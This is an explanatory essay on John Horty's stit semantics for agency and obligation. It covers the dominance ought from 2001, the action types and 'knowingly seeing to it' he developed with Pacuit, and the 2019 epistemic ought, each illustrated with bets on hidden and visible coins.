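# John Horty on epistemic oughts and action types in stit semantics

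## Horty's 2001 theory of what an agent ought to do

Stit semantics is a logic of agency. Its basic sentences have the form "α sees to it that A" (hence "stit"), where α is an agent and A is a state of affairs. The approach grew out of work by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu in the late twentieth century. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is older, and for most of its history it dealt with what ought to be the case. Combining the two gives a formal language for claims that a particular agent ought to do a particular thing. In his first theory, John Horty left aside whether the truth of such a claim depends on what the agent knows. He took up that question later, with Eric Pacuit in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (2017) and alone in "Epistemic oughts in stit semantics" (2019).

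In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, set out to show that what an agent ought to do differs from what ought to be the case about the agent. He also aimed to build a theory of what agents ought to do, based on an analogy between acting while the future is open and choosing under uncertainty. The core idea comes from his earlier *Agency and obligation* (1996), which defined an "ought" from a dominance ordering. This ordering ranks actions by whether one does at least as well as another however things turn out.

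### Moments, histories and choices

In the model, time branches toward the future but never toward the past. For example, at a moment m, an agent α decides whether to bet 5 dollars on a coin toss. If α bets, time branches again when the coin lands, into one course of events, h1, on which α wins, and another, h2, on which α loses. If α declines the bet, events follow a third course, h3.

Each of h1, h2 and h3 is a history: one complete course of events, with its past and its future included. All three pass through m. This matters for truth, because a sentence such as "α will win" has no truth value at m alone. It is true at m if things go on as in h1 and false if they go on as in h2. So stit theorists evaluate every sentence at an index, a moment paired with a history through it, written m/h. (The view that open claims about the future are neither true nor false at a moment is controversial.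 Horty takes it over from Belnap and colleagues and does not defend it in the book.)

Two operators quantify over the histories through a moment:

- □A is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m. A is then settled.
- ◇A is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for at least one history h′ through m.

Let W stand for "α will win". At m, ◇W is true and □W is false. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, distinguishes the chronological dimension, which runs along a history, from the dimension that runs across all the histories passing through a single moment. □ and ◇ belong to the second dimension, so neither operator moves the evaluation to a later moment.

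An agent acts at a moment by narrowing down the histories. The model therefore represents α's available actions at m as a partition of the histories through m, which means that each history belongs to exactly one action. In the betting case, α has two actions, gambling (K1 = {h1, h2}) and declining (K2 = {h3}). α can choose the action but not which of its histories occurs. If two histories stay together past m, they must belong to the same action at m. Histories h1 and h2 divide only when the coin lands, so they both belong to K1.

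The stit formula [α stit]A is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the action that α performs at m/h. In other words, α sees to it that A when α's action guarantees A. If G stands for "α gambles" and W for "α wins", then [α stit]G is true at m/h1, since G holds on both histories in K1. But [α stit]W is false there, even though α wins on h1, because K1 also contains h2, on which α does not win.

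This is a thin notion of action. It includes no intention, and Ramírez Abarca points out that the "choices" need not be deliberate ones: someone who raises an arm without thinking about it has still performed one of the available actions. It also has the odd consequence that every agent sees to it that every necessary truth holds. (A variant, the "deliberative" stit, avoids this by requiring in addition that A is not settled. Horty works with the simpler operator because each is definable from the other.)

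Requiring an action to guarantee its result can conflict with ordinary judgments about agency. In a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, McNamara imagines someone who aims a gun, fires, and hits the victim, although a random gust of wind could have knocked the bullet off course. On the stit analysis, the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit, because the shooter's action did not rule out the gust. McNamara objects that this "smacks of getting away with murder". The objection is fair if [α stit] is meant to capture everything ordinary speech counts as doing something. It has less force if the operator picks out only what is fully in an agent's control, which is how Horty uses it in the theory of obligation.

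When a second agent, β, acts at the same moment m, β's actions also partition the histories through m. If α and β have two actions each, their partitions together form a two-by-two grid, and in the model every cell must contain at least one history. This requirement, called independence of agents, means that nothing α does at m can take away an option that β has at m.

### The gambling problem

Horty next assigns each history h a number, Value(h), which measures how good that whole course of events is and doesn't change from moment to moment. In the betting case, α ends with 10 dollars after winning, 0 after losing and 5 after declining to bet. If only the money matters, h1, h2 and h3 have values 10, 0 and 5.

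We can now define "it ought to be that A" as true at a moment m if A holds on all the best histories through m. A traditional proposal, which Horty traces to Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, defines what an agent ought to do in terms of what ought to be: α ought to see to it that A just in case it ought to be that α sees to it that A. In ordinary cases the two sound interchangeable. If Arthur has a duty to visit his mother, then presumably it also ought to be that he visits her, and the reverse inference seems just as natural.

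The proposal withstands an objection from Peter Geach. He argued that, necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred, so if obligations to act were only facts about what ought to be, Fred could not have a duty to dance with Ginger unless Ginger had one to dance with Fred. Horty replies that Geach conflates three sentences. "Fred and Ginger dance together" is symmetrical, but "Fred sees to it that they dance together" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance together" are not equivalent, so the fact that one of them ought to hold does not imply that the other ought to.

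The gambling example refutes the Meinong/Chisholm proposal. On h1, the best history through m, α performs K1, which guarantees G. So it ought to be that α sees to it that α gambles, and by the proposal α ought to gamble. But nothing in the situation supports such a duty, since α cannot control how the coin lands and the bet may as easily end at 0 as at 10. Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, calls the example "completely convincing" and adds that the conclusion is doubly strange because it follows whatever the odds are. The proposal would imply the same duty even if the chance of winning the 10 dollars were one in a million.

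Bartha objects that the example counts only α's money. If the bookmaker's gains and losses count equally, every history is equally good, so no duty to gamble follows. Bartha fixes this flaw in the story by replacing the bet with a decision whether to permit research that might bring everyone cheap energy or might end in nuclear disaster. McNamara raises a more basic objection to the derivation, which moves from the goodness of gambling and winning to the claim that gambling, which winning requires, ought to be. This step relies on the principle that whatever is necessary for what ought to be ought itself to be, which philosophers have long disputed. Someone who rejects the principle could keep the Meinong/Chisholm proposal, but they would need another account of what ought to be, since the principle holds automatically on the "best histories" definition.

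### Dominance

Horty's replacement compares actions instead of histories. For two sets X and Y of histories through m, Y is at least as good as X if every history in Y has at least as high a value as every history in X. Y is better than X if, in addition, some history in Y has a higher value than some history in X.

Applying this directly to actions would miss some clear cases. Suppose α and β each put down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up, with the following values.

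| | β plays heads | β plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| α plays heads | 10 | 5 |
| α plays tails | 9 | 4 |

α's two actions are unranked when their outcomes are compared as whole sets. Heads is not at least as good as tails, because heads can lead to 5 and tails can lead to 9. Tails is not at least as good as heads, because tails can lead to 4 and heads can lead to 10. Yet α can argue for heads by what decision theorists call sure-thing reasoning. α has no influence on what β plays, and heads is better for α either way, by 10 to 9 if β plays heads and by 5 to 4 if β plays tails.

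To capture it, Horty divides the histories through m into states. A state for α is one combination of simultaneous choices by all the other agents; in the coin game the two states are "β plays heads" and "β plays tails". The definitions then run:

- An action K′ weakly dominates an action K if, in every state, the part of K′ that lies in that state is at least as good as the part of K that does.
- K′ strongly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
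- An action is optimal if no available action strongly dominates it.
- ⊙[α stit]A, "α ought to see to it that A", is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in every optimal action open to α at m.

In the coin game heads strongly dominates tails, heads is the only optimal action, and α ought to see to it that α's coin shows heads. (β ought to play heads too, though β does not need states to get there. β's heads leads to 10 or 9 and β's tails to 5 or 4, so a plain comparison of the whole sets is enough.)

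In the betting case there is no other agent and hence only one state. Gambling does not dominate declining, because it contains a history worth 0 and declining is worth 5. Declining does not dominate gambling either, because gambling also contains a history worth 10. Both actions are therefore optimal. Gambling guarantees G and declining guarantees ¬G, so ⊙[α stit]G and ⊙[α stit]¬G are both false, and α may do either. The result is the same if another agent makes the toss, because gambling is then better than declining in one state and worse in the other.

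The last definition assumes finitely many actions, which ensures that at least one is optimal. If two players compete to name the larger whole number, every choice is worse than some other, so none is optimal. For such cases Horty requires, roughly, that every action that doesn't guarantee A be strongly dominated by one that does, and that every action at least as good as the dominating one also guarantee A. On this definition, a player ought to name a number above 1,000, even though there is no particular number the player ought to name.

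The finite definition implies that if an agent ought to see to it that A, then the agent can do so, because at least one action is optimal and every optimal action guarantees A. It also implies that two agents never have conflicting obligations. If every optimal action of α guaranteed A and every optimal action of β guaranteed ¬A, then, by independence, some history would lie in an optimal action of each, and A would be both true and false on that history.

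The reasoning depends on α having no influence over the states. *Session 10* (2019), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture notes on the book, illustrates this with an example of Horty's. A student can study or slack. Passing is worth 4 after studying and 6 after slacking; failing is worth 0 after studying and 2 after slacking. Studying makes passing more likely, so passing and failing should not be treated as states. If they were, slacking would seem the better choice, because it is worth more whether the student passes or fails. But if the chance of passing is 80 percent after studying and 10 percent after slacking (figures invented for the notes), studying has an expected value of 3.2 and slacking 2.4. Horty avoids the mistake by treating only other agents' simultaneous actions as states.

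This restriction is cautious, and it omits some independent factors. Suppose a machine instead of β flips the second coin in the coin game, independently of α's choice. α's argument for heads is as good as before, but with no other agents there is only one state, so the obligation disappears. Horty acknowledged that nature and other people's later choices can also be independent of what α does, and he offered the restriction as a first approximation.

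McNamara thinks the theory yields too few obligations even when the states are other people's choices. Suppose someone has promised to be at an appointment and can get there only by car. At each crossing on the way, another driver could run the light and kill them. Staying at home is better in that state, and driving is better in the others. Neither action dominates, so the theory yields no obligation to keep the appointment, and much the same is true of many everyday duties. The usual remedy is to weigh outcomes by their probability, but Horty declines to do this because he thinks probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other people's free choices. McNamara accepts the theory for an agent who has only the range of possible outcomes to go on. He thinks people usually have more than that, though he does not claim to know what else they rely on. The obligations the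 theory does yield seem safe, because a stronger rule that ranked more pairs of actions without reversing any dominance could only reduce the number of optimal actions and so add obligations.

### Adding knowledge

A stit model that represents knowledge also has, for each agent, a relation of indistinguishability between indices. Indices m/h and m′/h′ are indistinguishable for α if nothing α knows distinguishes them. K_α A, "α knows that A", is true at m/h if A is true at every index that α cannot distinguish from m/h. Since every index is indistinguishable from itself, whatever α knows is true.

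In the betting case, suppose α can tell gambling from declining but cannot foresee how the coin will land. Then α cannot distinguish m/h1 from m/h2, but can distinguish both from m/h3. At m/h1, α knows that α gambles but does not know that α will win, although this is true at that index.

The definition of ⊙[α stit]A uses the histories through m, their values, α's actions and the actions of the other agents. It does not use the indistinguishability relation or K_α. Two models with the same tree, actions and values therefore yield the same obligations, whatever α knows in each. Even if α has no idea which side of the coin pays more, the definition implies that α ought to play heads. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, list three puzzles that the standard treatment of knowledge and obligation cannot handle, all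 involving bets on a coin that the agent cannot see.

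## Action types and what an agent can knowingly do

These puzzles about obligation rest on a simpler question about ability, which Horty and Pacuit took up in 2017. An agent can have an action that would bring something about without knowing which action it is. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who has to pick one card from a face-down deck of 52. The person has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds, because one of the available actions is to pick that card, but lacks the epistemic ability, because they don't know where it is.

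Stit theory already had a formula for causal ability, ◇[α stit]A, which is true when at least one action open to α guarantees A. Horty and Pacuit argue that two ways of adding the knowledge operator K_α to this formula seem natural but fail to express epistemic ability. The operator can go in front of the whole formula, K_α◇[α stit]A, or after the diamond, ◇K_α[α stit]A.

### Two bets on a coin

At moment m1, β puts a coin on a table, heads up or tails up. α then bets on which side is up, at moment m2 if β chose heads and at m3 if β chose tails. Each bet leaves exactly one history open.

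| | α bets heads | α bets tails |
|---|---|---|
| m2 (coin lies heads up) | h1: correct | h2: wrong |
| m3 (coin lies tails up) | h3: wrong | h4: correct |

Let W stand for "α bets correctly". W is true at m2/h1 and m3/h4 and false at m2/h2 and m3/h3. No money is involved, so the example concerns only what α can do.

Horty and Pacuit give two versions of the story, which differ only in α's information. In the visible version, α sees how the coin lies before betting and so can tell m2 from m3. But α still cannot distinguish m2/h1 from m2/h2, because the relation represents what α knows before settling on a bet. (In the earlier case of the 5-dollar bet, α could tell gambling from declining, so the relation there included knowledge of the action under way.) In the hidden version, α cannot see the coin and cannot distinguish any of the four indices from one another.

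Intuitively, α can knowingly win in the visible version by betting on the side that shows, but can only guess in the hidden version. A formula for epistemic ability should therefore be true in the visible version and false in the hidden one.

K_α◇[α stit]W is true in both. At m2, betting heads guarantees W, and at m3, betting tails does. So ◇[α stit]W is true at all four indices, and α knows it even without seeing the coin. But α knows only that one of the two bets would win, which doesn't help α choose between them.

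◇K_α[α stit]W is false in both. For it to be true at m2, K_α[α stit]W would have to be true at m2/h1 or m2/h2. The bet loses at m2/h2. It wins at m2/h1, but α cannot distinguish that index from m2/h2 and so does not know that the bet wins. The same reasoning applies at m3. Seeing the coin makes no difference, because α's uncertainty about which bet α will place is enough to make the formula false.

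### Types, labels and execution

To win, α needs to know that a certain action would succeed. In the models so far, α's actions are tokens, and each token belongs to one moment. Betting heads is the token {h1} at m2 and {h3} at m3. If α cannot tell which moment it is, no single token is available in every situation α considers possible. Horty and Pacuit conclude that if epistemic ability requires one action that the agent knows will guarantee the result, that action must be a type.

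Ramírez Abarca explains the distinction with the sentence "I opened the window of Fyodor's bedroom at 4 a.m. on Monday", which describes a token. "To open a window" describes a type. Logicians of action have not agreed on how specific a token must be or how general a type may be. Horty and Pacuit's models avoid the question by taking the types as given. They add three things to a stit model:

- a set of action types;
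- a label function, which assigns each token its type;
- an execution function, which takes a type, a moment and an agent, and returns the token that results when the agent executes that type at that moment.

The execution function is partial, meaning it returns nothing where the agent cannot execute the action type. For example, α cannot bet heads at m1, before the coin is on the table.

Two conditions connect the functions. If α performs a token at a moment, then executing that token's type at that moment must return the same token. And if executing a type returns a token, that token's label must be that type. Two different actions open to α at one moment therefore never share a type, since executing the type could not return both. So "betting" is too general to be the type of both {h1} and {h2}. Types can group actions only across moments or agents.

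In the coin examples, α has two action types. The tokens {h1} and {h3} have the type "betting heads", and {h2} and {h4} have the type "betting tails".

### Knowingly seeing to it

Horty and Pacuit use types to define a new operator, [α kstit]. To find out whether [α kstit]A is true at m/h:

1. Take the type of the action that α performs at m/h.
2. Find every moment m′ that has an index α cannot distinguish from m/h.
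3. Execute the type at each such m′, which gives one token per moment.
4. [α kstit]A is true at m/h if A is true at m′/h″ for every history h″ in each of these tokens.

*Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) glosses [α kstit]A as "α executes a type of action that α knows to guarantee A". Epistemic ability is then expressed by ◇[α kstit]A, which is true when α has an available action type that α knows to guarantee A.

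In the visible version, suppose α bets heads at m2/h1. The only moment α cannot rule out is m2, and executing "betting heads" there gives {h1}, on which W is true. So [α kstit]W is true at m2/h1, and ◇[α kstit]W is true at m2. α still cannot distinguish m2/h2 from m2/h1, but this no longer makes [α kstit]W false, because m2/h2 is used only to pick out the moment m2, and the type to execute there is the one α performs at m2/h1. Betting tails at m3 succeeds in the same way.

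In the hidden version, α can rule out neither m2 nor m3. Executing "betting heads" gives {h1} at m2 but {h3} at m3, and W is false on h3. Executing "betting tails" gives {h4} at m3 but {h2} at m2, and W is false on h2. Neither type guarantees W at both moments, so ◇[α kstit]W is false.

| | Visible coin | Hidden coin |
|---|---|---|
| ◇[α stit]W | true | true |
| K_α◇[α stit]W | true | true |
| ◇K_α[α stit]W | false | false |
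| ◇[α kstit]W | true | false |

α does not lose every epistemic ability when the coin is out of sight. If H stands for "α bets heads", ◇[α kstit]H is true in the hidden version, because "betting heads" guarantees H at both moments. α can knowingly bet heads but cannot knowingly win.

These results depend on the choice of labels. Suppose we labeled {h1} and {h4} "betting correctly" and {h2} and {h3} "betting incorrectly". Both conditions on the functions would still hold, and both types would be available at m2 and m3. But "betting correctly" guarantees W at both moments, so α would count as able to win knowingly without seeing the coin. The label "picking the queen of diamonds" would cause the same problem in the deck of cards example, but "picking the third card from the top" would not.

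The types therefore have to be things the agent can do at will, without finding out anything further. The formal definition does not require this, so whoever builds the model has to judge which types qualify, and that judgment already involves some idea of what an agent can knowingly do. The definition does not explain simple abilities, such as naming a side of a coin, but it is still informative because it explains complicated ones, such as winning a bet, in terms of them.

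### Two constraints on the models

Action types were already standard in computer science when Horty and Pacuit brought them into stit semantics. In alternating-time temporal logic, developed by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, the central formula ⟨⟨α⟩⟩A means that the agent α can ensure A. Later versions add knowledge. As Duijf and colleagues summarise that tradition, an agent has the epistemic ability to bring something about if and only if there is an available action type that the agent knows will guarantee it. Horty and Pacuit's analysis has the same form, and the two constraints they place on their models also have counterparts in that tradition.

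Constraint C1 requires that the same action types be available to the agent at indistinguishable indices. Without it, the definition of [α kstit] can break down. Suppose α knows that the coin lies tails up but doesn't know whether the bookmaker still takes bets on tails. At one of the moments α cannot rule out, "betting tails" guarantees a win. At the other, the execution function returns no token for that type, so the definition has nothing to evaluate. If we ignored the second moment, α would count as able to win knowingly, even though, for all α knows, the bet is no longer available. C1 excludes such cases from the models.

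C1 also ensures that epistemic ability implies knowledge of causal ability. If ◇[α kstit]A is true, some type guarantees A at every moment α cannot rule out. By C1, that type is available at all of these moments, so K_α◇[α stit]A is also true. The converse fails in the hidden coin example.

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca identify C1 with the constraint known in game theory and epistemic alternating-time logic as uniformity of strategies. The constraint suits games in which players know what moves they have but are unsure what has happened so far, though not every game of incomplete information, where players may be unsure about the structure or rules. The analysis does not cover someone who doesn't know which actions are open, like the bettor with the unreliable bookmaker.

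The other constraint, C4, makes ignorance a relation between whole moments. If α cannot distinguish m/h from some index at m′, then α cannot distinguish m/h from any index at m′. Both versions of the coin example satisfy C4. Horty and Pacuit acknowledge that their analysis makes most sense, and is most useful, when C4 holds.

One reason for C4 is that [α kstit] needs it to obey S5, the usual logic of knowledge, as Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) point out in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows what it knows and what it doesn't. Suppose that at m/h α performs some type and cannot rule out m′. The definition then considers the histories on which α executes that type at m′. Without C4, α's information on those histories could differ from its information at m/h, so α might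 be unable to rule out a further moment m″ on those histories even though it can at m/h. If the type fails to guarantee A at m″, [α kstit]A can be true at m/h while [α kstit][α kstit]A is false there. C4 prevents this by making α's information the same on all the histories through a moment.

Under C4, α can know only what is settled. If α knows that A, then A holds on every history through the present moment, so K_αA implies □A. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object to this with a story about a bomb squad, based on a *Mission: Impossible* film. Luther and Benji must each cut a wire at the same moment. Under C4, Luther cannot know which wire Benji is about to cut, because Benji's choice is still open, yet we might want to say that he does know. One could reply that Luther has only a well-founded expectation, since Benji could still cut the other wire. That is plausible if knowledge has to exclude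 every open possibility, but in everyday speech people often claim to know what a colleague is about to do.

C4 also explains why ◇K_α[α stit]A fails to express epistemic ability. If K_α[α stit]A is true on some history, then by C4 [α stit]A is true on every history through the moment, and so is A. The formula is therefore true only when A is settled and α could not have prevented it, so it cannot express an ability that α might leave unused. This result depends on C4, and Duijf and colleagues argue that the formula does express epistemic ability once the models are changed.

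### Knowledge before and during an action

Under C4, α does not know which of the available actions α is performing, unless there is only one. This sounds absurd if K_α covers everything α knows while acting, a problem Horty and Pacuit avoid with a distinction from economics. Ex ante knowledge is the information an agent has without taking into account the action it is now performing, while ex interim knowledge also takes into account that action and its effects. In their models, K_α expresses ex ante knowledge and [α kstit] expresses ex interim knowledge.

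Suppose again that α sees the coin lying heads up and bets heads. Ex ante, α does not know that the bet will win, because α could still bet tails, so K_αW is false at m2/h1. Ex interim, α knows that the bet is on heads and wins, so [α kstit]W is true. In the hidden version, α knows ex interim which side the bet is on, but not whether it wins. α learns that only when someone reveals the coin. Game theorists call knowledge at that stage ex post, and neither operator expresses it.

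Under C4, whatever α knows ex ante α also knows ex interim. If A holds on every history through every moment α cannot rule out, it holds whichever type α executes. So [α kstit]A can be true even when α has nothing to do with A. The simple operator [α stit] also allows this. In the visible version, let P be "β put the coin heads up". At m2 α knows P before betting, so [α kstit]P is true whatever α bets, although β placed the coin. [α kstit]A is therefore easier to read as "given what α is doing, α knows that A" than as a claim that α brought A about.

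Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also object that an agent in these models always knows ex interim which type it is executing. This follows from the definition, because executing a type guarantees, at every moment the agent cannot rule out, that the agent executes that type. In another part of their story, each of two bombs has its own detonator, and Ethan activates the fail-safe mechanism on one detonator without knowing which bomb it belongs to. They want to say that Ethan does not know which mechanism he has activated, since this may affect whether he is to blame for what follows.

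A suitable choice of types can handle this case. If the types are "activating the one on the left" and "activating the one on the right", and Ethan doesn't know which detonator is on which side, then he knows that he activated the left one but not which bomb it belongs to. The objection is stronger for absent-minded actions. If someone raises an arm without thinking, and the type is "raising an arm", they automatically know, ex interim, that they are raising an arm.

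## Obligations that depend on what the agent knows

In "Epistemic oughts in stit semantics", Horty uses action types to define what an agent ought to do given what it knows. He motivates the new definition with three bets for which his 2001 theory gives the wrong answer, even after we add a knowledge operator.

### Three bets on a hidden coin

The setting is again the hidden coin, but α can now decline to bet as well as bet heads or tails. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays 0. The three versions of the bet differ only in what α gets for declining. The value of a history is the amount α ends up with.

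| | Coin heads up (m2) | Coin tails up (m3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet tails | 0 | 10 |
| Decline, first bet | 5 | 5 |
| Decline, second bet | 10 | 10 |
| Decline, third bet | 0 | 0 |

Let G stand for "α gambles", which is true if α bets on either side, and W for "α bets correctly".

β has finished acting by the time α's turn comes, so there is only one state at m2 and one at m3, and the 2001 theory compares α's actions directly. In the first bet, the only optimal action at m2 is to bet heads, which pays 10, while betting tails pays 0 and declining pays 5. At m3 the only optimal action is to bet tails. Both actions guarantee G, so ⊙[α stit]G is true at every index α considers possible, and α knows that α ought to gamble. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, object that gambling is risky and could leave α with nothing. α could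 have had a certain 5 instead, and the verdict would be the same if declining paid 9.99.

In the second bet, declining pays 10 for certain, which is the most α could win by gambling. Intuitively α ought to decline. But at m2 betting heads also pays 10, so the 2001 theory counts both betting heads and declining as optimal. At m3 the same goes for betting tails and declining. ⊙[α stit]¬G is therefore false at every index, and α knows that it is false. (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca use a simpler version, in which α can only bet heads or decline. There the 2001 theory does require α to decline if the coin lies tails up, but not if it lies heads up, so α can have the duty without knowing it.)

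In the third bet, declining pays nothing, so α loses nothing by gambling, and the theory sensibly requires α to gamble. But it also requires α to win. The only optimal actions are betting heads at m2 and betting tails at m3, and each guarantees W. So K_α⊙[α stit]W is true, meaning that α knows that α ought to win. This knowledge is useless to α, who has no type of action that is sure to win and so cannot knowingly do what is required.

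### Why adding knowledge to the old ought fails

One natural definition of the epistemic ought, K_α⊙[α stit]A, fails in all three bets. It equates what α ought to do, given what α knows, with what α knows it ought to do. Whatever α knows is true, so this formula implies ⊙[α stit]A. Adding K_α can therefore remove obligations but never create them, and the second bet needs an extra one, the duty to decline. K_α also doesn't remove the unwanted duties to gamble in the first bet and to win in the third, because those duties hold at both m2 and m3 and α therefore knows about them.

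We could try putting the knowledge inside the ought instead. ⊙[α stit][α kstit]A is true when every optimal action is one by which α knowingly guarantees A. This removes the duty to win the third bet, because there is no bet that α knows will win. It does not help with the first bet, because betting heads is still the only optimal action at m2, and by betting heads α knowingly gambles, so α still ought to gamble. It also does not create a duty to decline the second bet, because betting on the correct side is still optimal.

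Neither formula changes how actions are ranked. The 2001 theory picks the best action at each moment separately, using the actual position of the coin. Betting heads is best at m2 only because the coin lies heads up, which α does not know. K_α then keeps what the best actions at m2 and m3 have in common, and both are gambles. But α cannot follow the plan "heads at m2 and tails at m3", since α cannot tell which moment it is.

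### When the coin is placed

The 2001 theory can handle one kind of ignorance, about what other agents are doing at the same moment. Suppose we change the second bet so that β puts the coin down at the moment α bets. β's two choices are then states. Declining pays 10 in both states, while each bet pays 10 in one and 0 in the other, so declining strongly dominates both bets and the 2001 theory requires it. If β instead puts the coin down a minute earlier and covers it, the theory no longer requires declining, although α knows no more in this case and the payoffs are the same.

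The analysis also gives the right results for the other two bets when α and β act together. In the first, no option dominates any other, so α may gamble or decline. In the third, betting heads and betting tails both strongly dominate declining, so α ought to gamble. But α has no duty to win, since betting heads loses in one state and betting tails loses in the other.

The problem therefore comes from treating β's earlier choice as a fixed part of the situation even when α does not know what it was. A possible remedy is to compare α's options across the moments α cannot tell apart, much as the 2001 theory compares them across states.

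### Ranking types of action

A token belongs to one moment only, so Horty ranks types, using the models he built with Pacuit. In those models the same types are available at indistinguishable moments, so it is always possible to compare two types at each of them. For an agent α at a moment m, the definitions run:

- A type τ′ weakly dominates a type τ if, at every moment α cannot distinguish from m, the token of τ′ is at least as good as the token of τ.
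- Strong dominance and optimality follow from weak dominance just as they did for actions in 2001.
- ⊙[α kstit]A, "given what α knows, α ought to see to it that A", is true at m/h if every optimal type guarantees A at every moment α cannot distinguish from m.

"At least as good" also means what it meant in 2001, and the moments α cannot distinguish from m include m itself.

In the first bet, betting heads is better than declining at m2 (10 against 5) and worse at m3 (0 against 5), while the reverse holds for betting tails. Each bet is also better than the other at one moment and worse at the other moment. No type is therefore ranked above another, and all three are optimal. Both bets guarantee G and declining guarantees ¬G, so α has no duty to gamble and no duty to decline.

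In the second bet, declining is as good as betting heads at m2 and better at m3. Declining is also as good as betting tails at m3 and better at m2. So it strongly dominates both bets, and α ought to decline.

In the third bet, declining pays 0 at both moments. Betting heads pays 10 at m2 and 0 at m3, so it strongly dominates declining, as does betting tails. It might seem that declining is optimal too, since any of the three options can leave α with nothing, but a type that is never better than another and sometimes worse is not optimal. The optimal types are therefore the two bets. Both guarantee G at both moments, so α ought to gamble. Neither guarantees W at both, so it is not the case that α ought to win. (In the version that Broersen and Ramírez Abarca give, α cannot decline the third bet. Both of the remaining options are then optimal, and the only question is whether α ought to win.)

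| | 2001 ought | 2019 epistemic ought |
|---|---|---|
| First bet: ought α to gamble? | yes | no |
| Second bet: ought α to decline? | no | yes |
| Third bet: ought α to gamble? | yes | yes |
| Third bet: ought α to win? | yes | no |

If α can see the coin, only one moment is left to consider, and ranking types is the same as ranking the tokens at that moment. The two oughts then agree in all three bets. For example, α no longer has a duty to decline the second bet, because α can now see which bet pays 10.

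The new ordering is as cautious as the old one. If α gets 10 or more for declining, α ought to decline, and if α gets 0 or less, α ought to gamble. For any amount in between, such as 0.01 or 9.99, all three action types are optimal, and α has no obligation to gamble or to decline.

The 2019 definition also omits the division into states, which creates a new problem of timing. In the 2001 coin game, heads is better for α whatever β plays (10 against 9, or 5 against 4). If β plays first and hides the coin, heads is better at both of the moments α cannot tell apart, so the new definition requires α to play heads. But if both play at once, there is only one moment, and without states neither of α's actions ranks above the other. Both types are then optimal, and α is no longer required to play heads. This is the fault of the 2001 theory in reverse. It seems easy to repair by comparing types state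 by state within each moment, as the 2001 theory compares tokens.

### What "can" means in "ought implies can"

The third bet is a hard case for the principle, often credited to Kant, that ought implies can. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, collect ten versions of the principle from the philosophical literature and write each as a stit formula. One of the weakest requires only that an agent's obligations not contradict one another. A much stronger one, "ought implies control", requires that the agent be able to guarantee what is required and also able to guarantee its opposite. Horty's 2001 theory implies a version between these two, which Van Berkel and Lyon call "ought implies ability". Under this version, if α ought to see to it that A, then ◇[α stit]A.

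α's supposed duty to win the third bet satisfies all ten. At m2, α can guarantee W by betting heads and can guarantee ¬W by betting tails, so α has both ability and control. Two of the versions are more lenient and say only that what is required *ought* to be possible, or ought to be within the agent's power. They hold too, because in this case it already is. Van Berkel and Lyon mention know-how as one of the things philosophers have meant by ability, but none of their formulas contains a knowledge operator. To reject the duty to win on the ground that α cannot do it, we need an eleventh version, in which "can" means "can knowingly".

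Scheall and Crutchfield defend a reading of this kind in *The Priority of the Epistemic*. They argue that "can" in such principles has to mean "deliberately can", since other meanings make the principles trivial and of no practical use. In their view, being able to do something deliberately means knowing enough to do it, including knowing how. An agent's ignorance therefore limits what the agent can be obliged to do.

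Ramírez Abarca and Broersen write the principle that fails in the third bet as K_α⊙[α stit]W → ◇K_α[α stit]W. But in Horty's models, ◇K_α[α stit]W is false even when α can see the coin, so the consequent should be ◇[α kstit]W.

For the new ought, the epistemic principle holds without exception:

⊙[α kstit]A → ◇[α kstit]A

The reasoning is the same as for the 2001 ought. If there are finitely many action types, at least one is optimal, and by executing it α knowingly guarantees whatever α ought to see to.

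An agent α in these models also always knows whether it has a given epistemic duty. The truth of ⊙[α kstit]A depends only on which moments α cannot tell apart, which action types are available there and what they lead to, and all of this is the same at every index α considers possible. This makes the new ought suitable for guiding action, but it is an idealisation because it assumes that α has worked out every consequence of what α knows. Real people can be unsure what they ought to do only because they have not thought it through.

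The new ought also holds trivially in some cases because [α kstit] does. In the third bet, α "ought" to see to it that there is a coin on the table, because α knows this before acting. Van Berkel and Lyon point out the same defect in traditional deontic stit logic, where an agent can be obliged to bring about a tautology. One fix is to also require that the agent could violate the obligation.

### Two oughts side by side

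Scheall and Crutchfield's argument suggests that the 2001 ought is not an ought, at least when the agent does not know enough to comply. Horty's 2019 theory keeps that ought. Its language contains both ⊙[α stit] and ⊙[α kstit], and the two can appear in the same sentence.

There are good reasons to keep the older ought, from 2001, alongside the epistemic one. A bystander who can see that the coin lies heads up can truly tell α, "You ought to bet heads". This advice is about what is best in the actual situation, not given α's ignorance. If α believes the bystander and so comes to know how the coin lies, the epistemic ought in the first and third bets changes to match. Having both oughts also helps to describe excuses. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give the example of doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but should be excused because they do not know how. Such doctors fail to do what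 the 2001 ought requires but violate no epistemic duty.

This may excuse agents from too much. Suppose that before the third bet α could lift the cover and look at the coin for free. The new ought does not require α to look, even though α could then be sure of winning. After looking, α could still bet on the wrong side, so looking leaves open histories worth 0 as well as histories worth 10. The same is true of not looking, and neither dominates the other. An agent who could easily have found out how to win therefore has no duty to find out, and no duty to win after staying ignorant.

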